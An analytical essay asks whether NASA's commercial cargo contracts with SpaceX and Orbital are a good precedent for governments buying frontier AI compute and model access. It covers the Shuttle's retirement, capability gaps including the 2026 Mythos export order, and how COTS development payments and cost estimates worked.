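# NASA's commercial cargo contracts as a precedent for governments buying frontier AI from a few companies

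## The space station, the Shuttle's retirement and the comparison with frontier AI

The International Space Station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit where a small international crew lives year-round. NASA, the US space agency, used the Space Shuttle, which it owned and flew, to carry supplies there until it retired the Shuttle in 2011. By then NASA had paid private companies to develop cargo craft, and since 2012 it has bought delivery flights from them. Supporters credit the arrangement with saving billions of dollars and creating an industry. Critics point to NASA's heavy dependence on one company, SpaceX.

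Governments are also buying advanced AI from a small number of firms, and the Brookings Institution report *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes this dependence as rising. Whether the cargo contracts predict how these purchases will turn out depends on why the contracts turned out as they did.

### From the Shuttle to bought flights

*Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's own history of the change, lists the station's needs as water, food and clothing for the crew, critical hardware, and experiments. Spare parts are a particular worry because a broken pump or computer must be replaced without waiting for a convenient launch date. In the early 2000s Tommy Holloway, then the station's programme manager, identified the timely delivery of critical spares as one of the programme's gaps.

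Spacecraft also have to take cargo away from the station. Scientists want their samples back intact and engineers want to examine failed equipment, while rubbish only needs to be removed. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station* (2018) uses these terms for the cargo moving each way. Upmass is cargo carried to the station, measured in kilograms. Returned downmass is cargo that lands on Earth intact inside the spacecraft, where staff can reach it within hours. Disposed downmass is cargo that burns up in the atmosphere.

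The Shuttle, which first flew in April 1981, carried both astronauts and cargo to orbit and back. On its last flight, in July 2011, the crew moved about 1,200 kg of food and more than 4,200 kg of spare parts, equipment and other supplies into the station. But the Shuttle was more expensive and less reliable than NASA had projected, and accidents destroyed *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in February 2003, killing both crews. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced a new policy to send astronauts back to the Moon and eventually to Mars. Under the policy, NASA was to retire the Shuttle in 2010 and acquire cargo transport to the station "as soon as practical and affordable".

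NASA responded with Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), a programme begun in 2006 that helped companies pay for developing cargo craft. Hackler sums up the idea as "Buy a ticket, not a vehicle", meaning that the companies would own the spacecraft and NASA would pay them to carry cargo. In August 2006 the agency picked SpaceX, then a young and little-known firm, and Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, and NASA ended its agreement in October 2007. Orbital Sciences replaced it in February 2008.

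Later in 2008, before either company had flown anything to the station, NASA signed the first Commercial Resupply Services contracts (CRS-1) with both of them. These covered the delivery flights themselves, at fixed prices. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station on a demonstration flight in May 2012, ten months after the last Shuttle mission, and the company's contracted deliveries began that October. Orbital's Cygnus craft made its own demonstration flight in 2013 and its first contracted delivery in 2014. In January 2016 NASA awarded a second round, CRS-2, to the same two suppliers and to a newcomer, Sierra Nevada Corporation. (Orbital Sciences had by then become Orbital ATK, and it is now part of Northrop Grumman.)

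Companies still fly cargo to the station, and had flown 55 commercial resupply missions by February 2026, according to *Perfecting Public-Private Partnerships* (Kim and Mangiuca, 2026), a report that the industry's trade association commissioned. SpaceX launched its 35th resupply mission on 13 October (Taveau, 2026, *NASA Science, Cargo Launch on 35th SpaceX Resupply Mission to Station*). A Northrop Grumman Cygnus followed on 29 November, carrying about 11,000 pounds, or 5,000 kg (Zakrzewski, 2026, *NASA’s Northrop Grumman CRS-25 Mission Overview*). It launched on a SpaceX rocket (Dodson, 2026, *NASA Science, Cargo Launch Aboard Northrop Grumman CRS-25*). That Cygnus and one other cargo craft arrived within a week of each other and brought the crew of seven nearly nine tons of supplies and experiments (NASA, 2026, *Tons of New Science and Supplies Unpacked and Activated Aboard Station*).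 The station is due to retire after 2030.

### Renting compute and buying model access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Few companies can make one, largely because training and running AI models takes so much compute, meaning chips, data centres and power. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without further help from its maker.

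Some developers publish their models' weights. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that users can then inspect, modify and run the models themselves. Other developers keep the weights private and sell model access, the right to use a model that runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's machines.

A government can therefore buy either computing power or access to a model, two quite different purchases that discussions of "buying AI" often conflate. An agency that rents compute decides what to run on it, such as a published model or one it has trained on its own data. If the provider raises the price or closes the account, the agency still has the model's weights and can look for other machines, although finding enough of them quickly may be hard. With model access, the agency sends questions or tasks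 to the supplier's model and receives the results. If the supplier withdraws the model, the agency loses it, even if it has rented machines elsewhere.

Losing access to a model is a practical concern. In June 2026 the US government moved to restrict foreign access to Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who runs Anthropic's Canadian competitor Cohere, told Fortune (2026) that the episode had made people aware of the "structural risk" of depending on a single entity.

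CSIS's *When to Use (and Not Use) “As a Service”* sorts government capabilities by who owns the equipment and who operates it. NASA owned and operated the Shuttle, whereas contractors own and operate the cargo craft. CSIS puts cloud computing in the same class as the cargo craft, which seems right for cloud services that a company manages from end to end. Rented machines on which an agency's own staff install and run a model look closer to another of CSIS's classes, in which the contractor owns the equipment and government personnel operate it. Buying access to a model is more like buying a cargo flight than renting machines is, because the agency hands something over and pays for the result, while the company keeps the means of producing it.

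The two purchases overlap further up the supply chain. The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that training costs have led every frontier AI company to form a compute partnership with one of the largest cloud firms. A government that buys only model access may thus depend on a cloud company with which it has no contract. Views differ on whether dependence on models or on infrastructure will matter more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) expects the US military to rely on commercial infrastructure at least as much as on commercial models, because it thinks no laboratory's lead in model performance is likely to last.

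### The argument from precedent

People who cite the NASA contracts as a guide to AI rarely spell out their reasoning. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. A government needs a capability that it lacks.
2. By paying early, it can bring several suppliers of that capability into being.
3. Several suppliers give it lower prices and protection against the failure of any one of them.
4. Dependence on the suppliers follows, along with the loss of functions that the contract did not price.
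5. Frontier AI resembles space cargo in the features that produced 1 to 4.

The conclusion is that governments buying frontier AI from a handful of firms should expect the same mixture of savings and dependence.

Premises 1 to 4 are claims about history, and NASA's documents lend each some support. On the second premise, Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, told Hackler's project that without NASA the company would probably be "limping instead of running". On the third, the NASA Office of Inspector General reports that the agency chose two companies in 2008 so that one could continue if the other failed, and three in 2016 for further protection. The auditors also found that the second round was more expensive than the first, so the premise's claim about price should be treated with caution.

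The history behind the fourth premise begins in 2000, when NASA paid four small businesses a total of $902,000 for a 90-day study of commercial craft that could resupply the station in a contingency, at a week's notice. The Shuttle was still flying, and private delivery was a backup. Fourteen years later, Hackler titled part of the closing chapter "From Contingency to Dependency". On functions without a price, the inspector general found that NASA had left downmass out of its pricing analysis.

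Premise 5 differs from the others because it applies a result from one field to another. A precedent predicts the outcome of a new case only if whatever caused the old outcome is also at work there. Other similarities, such as few suppliers, high costs and an anxious government, are weak evidence on their own. For example, having two suppliers protects NASA, or a government buying AI, against failure as long as no single event can stop both, so in either field one has to know what the suppliers share as well as how many there are.

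The case for COTS itself rested partly on precedent. Supporters often cited the transcontinental railroad of 1869, which government bonds and land grants had made possible, and the airmail contracts that followed a 1925 law and helped start passenger aviation. COTS succeeded as they had predicted, but NASA's results were much less even when it tried to repeat that success with other vehicles.

The Space Review's *Reassessing NASA procurement strategy* reviews later NASA projects, which were in the same industry and used much the same kind of contract. Boeing lost $2 billion on a fixed-price contract for an astronaut capsule, which had to return from its first crewed flight without its crew. One of two companies developing lunar spacesuits withdrew. A programme of small robotic Moon landers had produced one success, one failure, two partial failures and two cancellations.

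The Space Review's explanation is that fixed prices suit further copies of a known product but can go badly wrong for a new one. This can only be part of the answer, since Dragon and Cygnus were also unproven when NASA signed CRS-1. Money may be another part, since the lander contracts averaged less than $130 million each, while missions in NASA's low-cost planetary class have a cost cap of $500 million. Kim and Mangiuca favour public-private partnerships but call the evidence on them mixed across infrastructure, transport and health. They advise agencies to look first at market conditions, including how many customers exist outside government. If the cargo model does not transfer reliably from low Earth orbit to the Moon, it may not transfer to data centres either.

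### Who has made the comparison

The most direct appeal to the example comes from Vincent Peters, who worked on SpaceX's astronaut flights and on Starlink, its satellite internet network. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *America must follow SpaceX example to win artificial intelligence race* (2026), Peters argues that the winners in AI will be those who control power, compute, connectivity and distribution. He presents SpaceX as an infrastructure company that investors and policymakers mistook for a rocket company. The piece does not discuss what NASA paid for or on what terms, so it offers little about AI policy that one could test.

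Advocates of commercial space have written more about the purchasing model itself, though mostly about its use in other fields. Gedmark (2025), in *The Commercial Imperative*, urges the US military to buy commercial systems first, citing NASA's experience of buying astronaut flights from private companies. Gedmark led the industry's lobbying for those flights, and the publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in companies that would gain from such a rule. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A 2006 NASA program shows how government can move at the speed of startups* proposes programmes like COTS for nuclear and geothermal energy, unmanned aircraft and high-speed travel. Neither piece mentions AI.

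*Sovereignty for sale* (Freedman, 2026), a newsletter essay on British dependence on technology firms, compares NASA's reliance on SpaceX with the US government's dispute with Anthropic over the use of its AI. NASA needs SpaceX's rockets to resupply the station, Freedman writes, but SpaceX is an American company, so Washington can force it to comply as a last resort, as it was then trying to do with Anthropic. On this view, dependence on such a company is a single point of failure for the United States and a threat to independence for every other country. NASA was buying from firms under its own government's laws, so its record is less useful for forecasting what happens when a government buys its AI from abroad.

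The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, attributes NASA's dependence on SpaceX to the company's ability to underbid and outperform its rivals, which it says eroded an older habit of awarding several contracts for the same mission. That account is incomplete for station cargo, because NASA signed with three companies in 2016, so its dependence there cannot have come from a decision to use only one. The Space Review raises a different worry, that SpaceX might drop its Dragon capsule to concentrate on data centres in space. SpaceX has merged with xAI, an AI developer, so the company that dominates the station cargo market also supplies frontier AI.

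Research on AI policy has also drawn on other parts of NASA's history. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) takes its lesson from Apollo, the Moon programme of the 1960s and 1970s, and praises strict procurement standards. Under Apollo, the government owned the missions and supervised its contractors closely, an older approach that NASA tried to move away from with COTS. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) traces the "other transaction", a flexible kind of government agreement, to the law that founded NASA in 1958. The paper considers these agreements in the context of military AI, and COTS used the same authority. This shared legal origin gives a buyer no evidence about prices or dependence.

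Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point study of which terms and results of the cargo contracts would recur when a government buys compute or model access. The advocates rely on premises 2 and 3, and the critics on premise 4. When either side extends the lesson to AI, it takes premise 5 for granted.

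## The capability gap: losing a vehicle and never having had one

When the last Shuttle landed in July 2011, NASA still had astronauts aboard the station and no spacecraft of its own to reach them. The argument from precedent starts from the premise that a government needs a capability it lacks. That was plainly true of NASA, and it is also true of a government that wants a frontier model today. But NASA had lost a capability it once had, whereas governments have never had frontier models. This difference affects how much a buyer knows about what it is buying and how long it has to prepare.

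A capability gap is a period in which a government still needs something it can no longer supply for itself. NASA owns no craft that carries crews to the station today, but few people would say its gap is still open, because American companies fly the missions under US law. On this reading, "for itself" includes supply by domestic companies, and a foreign supplier can meet the need in the meantime without closing the gap.

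The term "capability gap" is often used for other problems too. A government has a shortage when it can supply a capability but not enough of it, like a laboratory whose researchers queue for time on its own supercomputer. It lags behind industry when its own version works but companies have something better. Or it may need a capability it never owned, rather than one it lost.

### What NASA lost in 2011

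The Shuttle carried astronauts and cargo to the station and back. After it retired, the United States regained these abilities at different times, and carrying astronauts took the longest. Russia's Soyuz capsule became the only way for crews to reach the station, and NASA bought seats from the Russian space agency. The NASA Office of Inspector General puts the total at $3.5 billion for 63 seats between 2006 and 2018, an average of about $56 million each, for astronauts from NASA and its partner agencies.

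Individual prices ranged from $21.8 million to $81.9 million for a round trip. Inflation over those years would explain only a small part of this nearly fourfold difference. The lack of any competitor probably explains much of the rest, although Russia's costs may have changed too.

The gap opened when the Shuttle retired, leaving NASA with no alternative to Russia, and closed in 2020, when SpaceX began carrying astronauts to the station. NASA had started buying from Russia five years before the Shuttle retired, so the purchases alone were not a gap.

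By the end of 2017, NASA had spent about $3.9 billion helping American companies develop crew vehicles so that it could stop depending on Soyuz. That was more than its whole Soyuz bill, and none of the vehicles had yet carried anyone.

The gap in cargo was shorter and much less serious. Russian and Japanese craft carried supplies for NASA when it needed them, and a European craft did so until 2014. For the ten months before Dragon's first visit, NASA had no American craft to deliver cargo, but its partners kept the station supplied. During that time, NASA could not bring bulky equipment home intact, because the partners' cargo craft burned up on reentry.

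NASA was also well prepared. President Bush had announced the Shuttle's retirement more than seven years before the final flight, and the agency used that time to start COTS and sign CRS-1. Its engineers had supplied the station themselves and knew what a cargo craft had to do, which must have helped them judge the companies' proposals. An agency buying its first frontier model has no comparable experience to check a supplier's claims against.

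### The public share of compute

No government appears ever to have owned a frontier model, but governments once led in AI computing capacity. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the early AI supercomputers, including Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The private sector had 40% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% by 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the public sector's 2025 share below 20%.

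Public capacity still grew during this period. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7. Over six years, those rates would multiply public capacity by about 34 and private capacity by nearly 390.

According to a more recent Epoch AI count of chip ownership, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The two counts use different data, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both are consistent with public-sector compute growing more slowly than private-sector compute.

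Spending could in principle narrow this lag behind industry, but the sums are very large. Human Progress quotes an Epoch AI projection that, if current trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The Genesis Mission and its machines

The US Department of Energy has responded by sharing machines with the companies that make them. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a department-led programme that aims to double scientific productivity within a decade using AI (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

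The programme's first major machine is Lux, at Oak Ridge, which has more than 4,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. It entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, in 14th place in November 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) lists two larger systems for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago: Equinox, with 10,000 GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. For comparison, Epoch AI lists plans by xAI for 550,000 GPUs at a single site in Memphis.

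Ownership of such machines is hard to summarize. At Oak Ridge, the laboratory provides the site, the companies pay for the hardware and software, and both sides share the computing power, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Reuters. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Lux for the department, describes the chipmaker AMD as a co-investor.

Computing time on Lux is measured in node-hours, each an hour on one of its about 500 linked computers. Half of the annual total of 3.5 million goes to the Genesis Mission. The facility reserves the other half for paying public and private partners, and AMD uses some of that half for development and testing. The government therefore has priority for only half of the computing time on a machine it runs.

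Energy Secretary Chris Wright has presented this as a deliberate choice. "The government is not going to design the new biggest machines," he said, as reported by GovCIO Media. Companies have also offered much of what scientists will use on top of the hardware. In October 2026, eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

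By contrast, one round of federal Genesis grants totaled $293 million, and large teams had to include a private partner to apply. Companies can donate credits instead of cash and value them at their normal prices. They contribute in the hope of later revenue (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). If scientists build their work on donated credits, their agency may have to pay full price later.

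So far this gives the government compute and access to other people's models, but the department expects researchers to train new frontier models for open science on Solstice and Equinox. If they succeed, the US government might become the first government to own a frontier model.

### The case for public AI

Some people want governments to build this capability for national security reasons. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, calls for the government to provide, own and operate data, cloud infrastructure and models. It also calls for regulating private AI firms like public utilities.

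The security argument for a public alternative begins with the risk that a contractor could withhold a critical service because its leaders disagree with the government. The paper cites Elon Musk's control of Starlink during the war in Ukraine as a warning. With a public alternative, the government could continue without the contractor. It would also be a better customer, because staff who build AI systems can judge contractors' proposals, and competition from the public system gives contractors a reason to keep prices down.

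The paper also argues, on safety grounds, that public employees and independent researchers need to be able to build their own frontier models to study the most dangerous ones properly. It adds that it would be better for such a model to be encountered first by public servants, whom voters can hold to account, than by corporate engineers.

Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* rejects most of this, drawing on work in government supercomputing and the AI infrastructure business. Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle, because industry pays AI specialists far more and a bigger budget would not by itself provide the clear mission and working culture that keep good people.

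Lockwood also thinks the paper overlooks arrangements that already work. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have relied on contractors for decades. A contractor runs Oak Ridge, and companies such as IBM and HPE build the computers. Much of the software behind AI is open source, so the government can already help develop it. Lockwood says it is "not tractable, full stop" to train frontier models in competition with the largest companies so that researchers can inspect the models.

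The objection about people is the hardest to answer, and the Genesis Mission has taken the route Lockwood prefers. But a partnership over compute does not settle who controls the models, which is the main concern of the Vanderbilt paper. The Shuttle gives each side some support, because owning it gave NASA control of its own flights for 30 years but cost more than planned.

Lockwood also asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld a critical service from the government over a political difference. In June 2026 a US agency did lose a frontier model, but the cause was an order from the US government, a possibility neither side had discussed.

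### How agencies gained and lost Mythos

Anthropic has released some of its most capable models only to selected users. In April 2026 it gave early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, through Project Glasswing. The programme grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

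Being part of the US government did not guarantee access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, was using the model by mid-April, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to cut Anthropic off (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The White House was meanwhile in talks about wider federal use (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Two months later, agency technology leaders still lacked clear direction on how to get the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026).

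Then, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a related model released to the public three days earlier. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

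Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 as a result, although Defense One reports that the agency may have kept earlier versions. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that these included the teams that attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, because their permission to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). By 30 June, it had lifted the export controls on both models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 then returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 had come back only for the approved American group (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026).

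If a domestic supplier counts as part of a government's own supply, this was a real capability gap, because the NSA's teams lost access to a model they still needed. The US government caused the gap itself, as it had in 2011. Unlike NASA, which had years of notice, the NSA had no warning. But the controls lasted only 18 days, while NASA went almost nine years without an American vehicle for its astronauts.

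How much the teams lost depends on what they could use instead. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), one analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days. Booz Allen says a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. Both companies have an interest in an impressive figure. Even if it is accurate, it suggests that losing the model makes this kind of work much slower but still possible, whereas NASA had no slower way of launching its own astronauts.

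Doing the work more slowly may not be enough if attackers have similar tools. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in the same month that frontier AI could sharply change the threat from cyberattacks within months. An agency's need for a frontier model can grow even if its own work doesn't change, because that need depends partly on what its adversaries have, whereas the station's needs depended mostly on the size of its crew and its research programme.

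Anthropic has since given American agencies a more settled way to get access. On 30 November 2026 it made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate and that can handle export-controlled military data. Public-sector security teams can apply, and Anthropic verifies them. A future order against foreign access might not affect these users, since Anthropic could more easily separate them from other users. They would still depend on Anthropic and Amazon to keep the model running.

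### Governments that buy from abroad

The June directive applied to foreign governments as well as to companies and individuals, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. Most governments could lose access this way, because few countries have a frontier developer. In the database behind Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

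A government with no domestic supplier is in much the same position as NASA was when it bought Soyuz seats. It lacks powers that NASA had when buying Dragon flights, the more familiar comparison.

| | Dragon cargo flights | Soyuz seats | Frontier models from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's legal power over the seller | Strong | None | Little |
| Buyer's part in development | NASA shared the cost | None | Usually none |
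| Who can stop the supply | SpaceX or the US government | Russia | The company or its government |
| Alternatives | Cygnus and partners' cargo craft | None until 2020 | Older models, published weights, other companies |

Legal power makes the largest difference. Freedman noted that Washington could ultimately compel SpaceX to fly. It had no such power over Russia's space agency, and a British or German minister has no legal power to make Anthropic disregard an American export order.

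Russia had a monopoly on seats, while several American companies sell frontier models and want foreign customers. Their competition may well keep prices down, but it offers less protection against restrictions, because the US government can restrict all of them. While Anthropic's two models were under export control, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, as the South China Morning Post reported. A foreign government with contracts at both companies would probably have had neither one's newest model. It would have kept Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover, so the loss would have been smaller than losing a Soyuz seat.

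Russia was also a partner in the station and had its own reasons to keep crews flying. Few buyers of AI have comparable leverage over their supplier. Britain has some, because it can offer American developers skilled testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped Anthropic probe Fable's safeguards before the launch. But permission to test a model doesn't extend to using it across British departments, and the June ban made no exception for allies.

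The European Union is investing in compute. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Xinhua's report that month, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, cites a plan from European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen for seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, costing about €30 billion. European governments could use the centres to run models whose weights they hold, and European developers could train new models there. The centres would not give them access to a private American model, because its owner decides where the weights go.

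Compute could, however, help create a domestic supplier. Epoch AI lists a planned one-gigawatt campus in France with about 500,000 Nvidia chips, due in 2028, and names the French developer Mistral as its user. If Mistral reached the frontier, the French government's position would be much closer to NASA's when it bought Dragon flights, although France would still rely on an American company for chips.

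NASA's capability gap is a partial precedent for governments buying frontier AI. Governments need frontier models and lack them, so premise 1 holds, but none has the experience or the long notice that NASA had as the former operator of the Shuttle. The US government's shortfall is mostly a lag in compute, and it faces a true gap only when it loses access to a model it relies on. For governments that buy from abroad, the closest precedent is NASA's reliance on Soyuz, which NASA ended only by funding domestic suppliers.

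## Paying companies to build: the anchor customer

NASA got its domestic suppliers by spending money before there was anything to buy. The second premise of the argument from precedent generalises from this, claiming that a government can create several suppliers of a new capability by paying early. COTS is good evidence that this can happen. But a few hundred million dollars was a lot of money in that market, and the market for frontier AI is very different.

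### What makes a customer an anchor

An anchor customer is an early buyer that commits to buying enough to change what a supplier builds. In a shopping centre, for example, a department store that signs a lease early makes the rest of the project easier to finance. American space law has included a version of this idea since 1992. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* defines "anchor tenancy" as an agreement by the government to buy enough of a commercial space product or service, for its own missions, to make a commercial venture viable.

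Governments also give companies money in ways that look similar. A subsidy supports a company whether or not the government wants the product for itself. An investor provides capital and expects a financial return. An ordinary large buyer, such as a ministry buying laptops for 100,000 staff, may spend a great deal, but the supplier would make much the same product without it.

Hackler describes NASA as an investor and advisor in COTS, but the agency took no title to the vehicles. Its return was to be the chance to buy flights, though the agreements did not commit it to buying any. On their own, the agreements were closer to a subsidy with conditions than to an anchor purchase. NASA became an anchor customer in December 2008, when it ordered 20 cargo flights for $3.5 billion under CRS-1.

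Under the U.S. Code's *Anchor tenancy and termination liability*, NASA may sign a multiyear anchor contract only if it determines, among other things, that private capital is at risk, that there are identified customers outside the US government, and that the venture's long-term survival does not depend on continued government demand. COTS rested on a different legal authority, but these conditions are a fair test of whether early public money is likely to produce a lasting industry.

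### How COTS paid for development

Although rockets were for sale, NASA's acquisition team concluded that no American company yet sold a craft that could find the space station, approach it safely and attach to it. The team therefore kept development separate from the purchase of deliveries.

For the development phase, NASA used funded Space Act Agreements, which fall outside the government's ordinary procurement rules. In a traditional cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the contractor's costs, adds a fee, approves the designs and owns the result. COTS worked differently:

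1. NASA announced goals and left the design to the companies. They could offer to carry cargo outside a pressurised cabin, inside one, or inside one and back to Earth, with astronauts as a later option.
2. Officials judged the business plan as well as the engineering, including whether the company could raise the rest of the money.
3. NASA and each winner agreed on a list of technical and financial milestones, with a fixed payment for each. SpaceX's original agreement had 22 milestones worth up to $278 million, and Orbital's had 19 worth up to $170 million.
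4. The company found the money to do the work. NASA paid after checking that the company had met the milestone's criteria, and it paid the same amount however much the work had cost.
5. The companies finished with demonstration flights, including a visit to the station.

NASA needed only 14 people to manage the two cargo agreements and five early ones for crew vehicles, with about ten more on call for technical advice. The agreements also let NASA change its rules for visiting spacecraft more than 70 times without paying the companies extra. Under a conventional contract, many of those changes would probably have led to a negotiation over price.

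Although the payments were fixed, the totals rose when NASA added milestones in fiscal year 2011. SpaceX's agreement grew 42% to $396 million, and Orbital's grew 69% to $288 million. The House Science Committee (2011) observed that NASA had by then spent over $1.25 billion on commercial cargo, including advance payments for deliveries, and that neither company had flown a demonstration to the station.

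*Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013) reports that SpaceX completed the last of its 40 milestones in August 2012. Both companies had agreed to demonstrate deliveries in less than three years. NASA officials told the agency's Office of Inspector General that such projects typically take five to six years (*Commercial Cargo*, 2013). Each company took more than five and a half years to reach the station after signing its agreement. COTS therefore doesn't seem to have saved NASA much time, though it may have saved a good deal of money.

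Each company paid more than half the cost of developing its own system. SpaceX put in $454 million (53%) and Orbital put in $590 million (58%). Orbital told SpaceNews in 2013 that it had invested more than twice as much as NASA had through COTS. This matches the final figures only if other public money, which helped pay for Orbital's launch site in Virginia, is left out. Both companies still had a lot to lose. The Center for Growth and Opportunity argues that companies hoping to sell a product afterwards will not share the cost of building one they know to be inefficient.

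### The failure of Rocketplane Kistler

Rocketplane Kistler, one of the three companies that NASA funded through COTS, never flew. Kistler Aerospace had been developing a rocket called the K-1 since 1994 and had filed for bankruptcy protection in 2003. In February 2004 NASA awarded it a $227 million contract without a competition. SpaceX protested to the Government Accountability Office, which sided with SpaceX, and NASA had cancelled the contract by July. Rocketplane Limited then bought Kistler, and in 2006 the combined company won a COTS agreement worth up to $207 million.

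Rocketplane Kistler had to raise another $500 million from private investors. NASA recognised the risk and kept the early milestone payments small until the money was secure. The company completed three milestones and received $32.1 million, but it could not close its financing. NASA had paid about 16% of the agreement's value when it ended the agreement. It then put $170 million of the remaining money into its agreement with Orbital.

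The Center for Growth and Opportunity suggests that NASA would have kept paying under the abandoned 2004 contract as the schedule slipped. Nobody can know, but it is plausible. A missed milestone gives officials a reason to stop paying without anyone having to admit to a bad choice.

Rocketplane Kistler blamed its failure mainly on the lack of a guaranteed customer. Its investors knew that NASA was the only reliable buyer of station deliveries, and NASA would not promise to buy any. The company had an obvious interest in this explanation, and SpaceX kept going under the same uncertainty. But NASA's programme office largely accepted the point. In a paper that Hackler reprints, the office advised NASA not to expect companies to raise money from financial markets unless the agency would commit to buying their services. Development payments helped companies get started, but the prospect of orders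 seems to have mattered more to private lenders and shareholders.

### How much NASA saved

Supporters often say that Falcon 9, the rocket that launches Dragon, cost a tenth of what NASA would have spent on it. The claim comes from the NASA-Air Force Cost Model, software that predicts the cost of a vehicle from its weight and technical features, using data on past projects. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) contains two rounds of estimates, in 2010 dollars:

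| | Traditional NASA approach | Commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate | $1,383 million | $443 million |

SpaceX spent about $390 million: $300 million on Falcon 9 and $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, which contributed to Falcon 9's design. NASA verified these costs, according to an agency report quoted in Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*.

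The tenfold saving depends on NASA's first estimate of what Falcon 9 would have cost under a traditional approach. NASA staff then visited SpaceX and learned that the rocket used more off-the-shelf hardware, and more hardware from Falcon 1, than they had assumed. They also corrected errors, such as structural weight entered as electronics. Their estimate fell by nearly two-thirds, although the new figure covered two test rockets instead of one. By the revised estimate, SpaceX built Falcon 9 for between a quarter and a third of the traditional cost.

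Kim and Mangiuca cite a different comparison from the same analysis, in which a cost-plus contract could cost about three times as much as a fixed-price one. This is the ratio between the two revised estimates, but the traditional estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for problems, which the commercial estimate leaves out. Without those items, the traditional estimate is $900 million, about twice the commercial one.

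The analysts also had to enter into the model how the two kinds of project differ. They assumed that a commercial project would have an efficient team, stable requirements and no government oversight, and that a traditional one would have a less efficient team, unstable requirements and oversight. These assumptions may be realistic, but the model's results are not evidence for them. NASA acknowledged elsewhere that the model's database contained no commercial projects.

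SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence, though NASA did not study in detail why it was so low. The company credited its small workforce, its modest facilities and its practice of doing most of the work itself. It estimated that outsourcing a dollar's worth of work would cost three to five dollars after subcontractors added their overheads and profit.

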